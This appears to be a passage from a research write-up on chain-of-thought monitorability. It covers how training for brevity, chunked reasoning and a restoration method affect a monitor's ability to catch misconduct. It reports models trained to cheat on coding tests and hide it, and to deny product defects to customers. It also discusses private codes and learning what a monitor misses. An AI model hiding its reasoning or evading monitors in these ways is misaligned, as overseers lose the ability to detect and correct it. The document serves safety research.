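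Given the 40-minute result, the strongest models may now be able to solve many AIME problems without written reasoning, since AIME allows an average of 12 minutes per problem. AIME is therefore becoming a poor test of whether a leading model has to write out its reasoning, though it can still show whether a small model loses accuracy when it reasons in chunks.

### What clearer reasoning costs

Shorter reasoning takes less compute but can leave a monitor with less to read. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off by training GPT-OSS 120B to reason more briefly and then trying to restore the lost monitorability. They had another language model rate the reasoning's coverage and legibility from 0 to 4 and combined the two ratings into one score.

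| Benchmark | Original score | After 200 steps of shortening | After restoration | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 3.68 | 72.5% |

On GPQA-Diamond, restoring a little over half of the lost monitorability used up about a fifth of the token savings. On AIME, less than a quarter of the lost monitorability was restored and more of the savings were used up, though the restoration training used only GPQA questions. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved, so restoring monitorability in this experiment took extra tokens but did not reduce accuracy.

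Chunking saves computation by removing earlier steps from the model's context at each reset, but the operator can keep a copy of them, whereas training for brevity removes steps from the trace altogether. Chunking can therefore save computation without making the model less monitorable. The risk to monitorability is greater when developers also reward brevity, as *InftyThink+* did in the version that rewarded finishing in fewer chunks.

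The restoration method rewards reasoning that makes the model's output more predictable. For each question x, the model makes n attempts, each with its own reasoning z and output o. The reward for attempt i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose there are eight attempts and the output is a single token. If it has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 10% after each of the other seven, the average is 18.75% and the reward is log(0.8/0.1875), or about 1.45. If the output is equally likely whichever reasoning comes before it, the reward is 0, because the reasoning says nothing about the output that the question doesn't.

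A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalising the model when a given piece of reasoning starts to lead to different outputs, so that existing words keep their effects. They also focus training on the least informative attempts and never use a monitor's verdicts, because the model could learn from them what a particular monitor misses.

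They tested the method on a Qwen2.5-7B model that they had trained to cheat on coding tests and hide it. Cheating fell from 86.3% of attempts to 26.6%, and the share of real solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, up from 1.4%, while its false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The reasoning became about four and a half times as long, but length wasn't the main reason for the improvement. A model that Anwar and colleagues trained only to write more reached almost the same length, and the monitor caught just 3.9% of its cheating.

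Reasoning can become more monitorable without using more tokens. In another test, GPT-OSS 120B had learned to deny product defects to customers. The training method reduced the denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, compared with 39.5% before. The reasoning stayed about the same length. The method also helped models whose reasoning had not been damaged first. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose by 5 to 11 points on three sets of harmful requests.

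The reasoning in the coding, customer-service and harmful-request tests averaged fewer than 500 tokens, about a sixteenth of a single 8,000-token context. Anwar and colleagues expect longer tasks with several steps to be harder, because scoring alternative continuations takes increasing amounts of computation. Bounded contexts would limit that computation, since the model would reread at most the question, the carryover and one chunk. A monitor that wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless chunks would still flag about 60% of harmless 96,000-token traces, so these error rates would be far too high for checking every chunk.

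### A direct test of chunked reasoning

The main experiments on bounded context compared accuracy, speed and memory. To compare monitorability, researchers would train two copies of one model on the same problems, one with bounded context and one with full context, and run the same evaluations on both. They could also check whether changes in accuracy or reasoning length explain changes in monitorability, as *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) does. That paper uses eight tasks to compare models that run their layers a different number of times per token. It found no significant correlation between changes in monitorability and changes in either accuracy or reasoning length.

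The placement of the hint that tempts the model to misbehave would matter most. A hint in the question stays in view after every reset, so a chunked model never has to write it down to remember it. A hint in a tool result from chunk 1 soon drops out of the context, and in a loop that carries only text, it can influence chunk 10 only through the carryovers in between. If bounded contexts make reasoning more monitorable, the advantage should be much larger when the hint is in the tool result. An equal advantage in both cases would suggest another cause, such as the chunked model writing more.

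The same monitor should then judge each attempt four times, using the whole log, one chunk with its question and carryover, the carryovers alone, and the actions alone. Comparing its results on the whole log and on single chunks would show how much evidence is spread across resets. Comparing its results on the carryovers and on the whole log would show how much evidence a customer misses by seeing only compacted reasoning. Testing a third copy of the model that keeps its cached vectors, as *MEMENTO* does, would show whether that hidden channel makes misconduct harder to detect.

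Such a test would need only about 290 cases of misconduct from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a monitor that catches 80% of misconduct from one that catches 70%. If a model misbehaves in a tenth of its attempts, it would have to make about 2,900 attempts. If each attempt used 36,000 tokens, the average for the Delethink model with a 96,000-token budget on AIME 2024, the total would be about 104 million tokens. Generating them would take roughly three and a half hours on one H100 at the speed Aghajohari and colleagues measured for their 1.5-billion-parameter model. A model large enough to show misconduct worth studying would take considerably longer.
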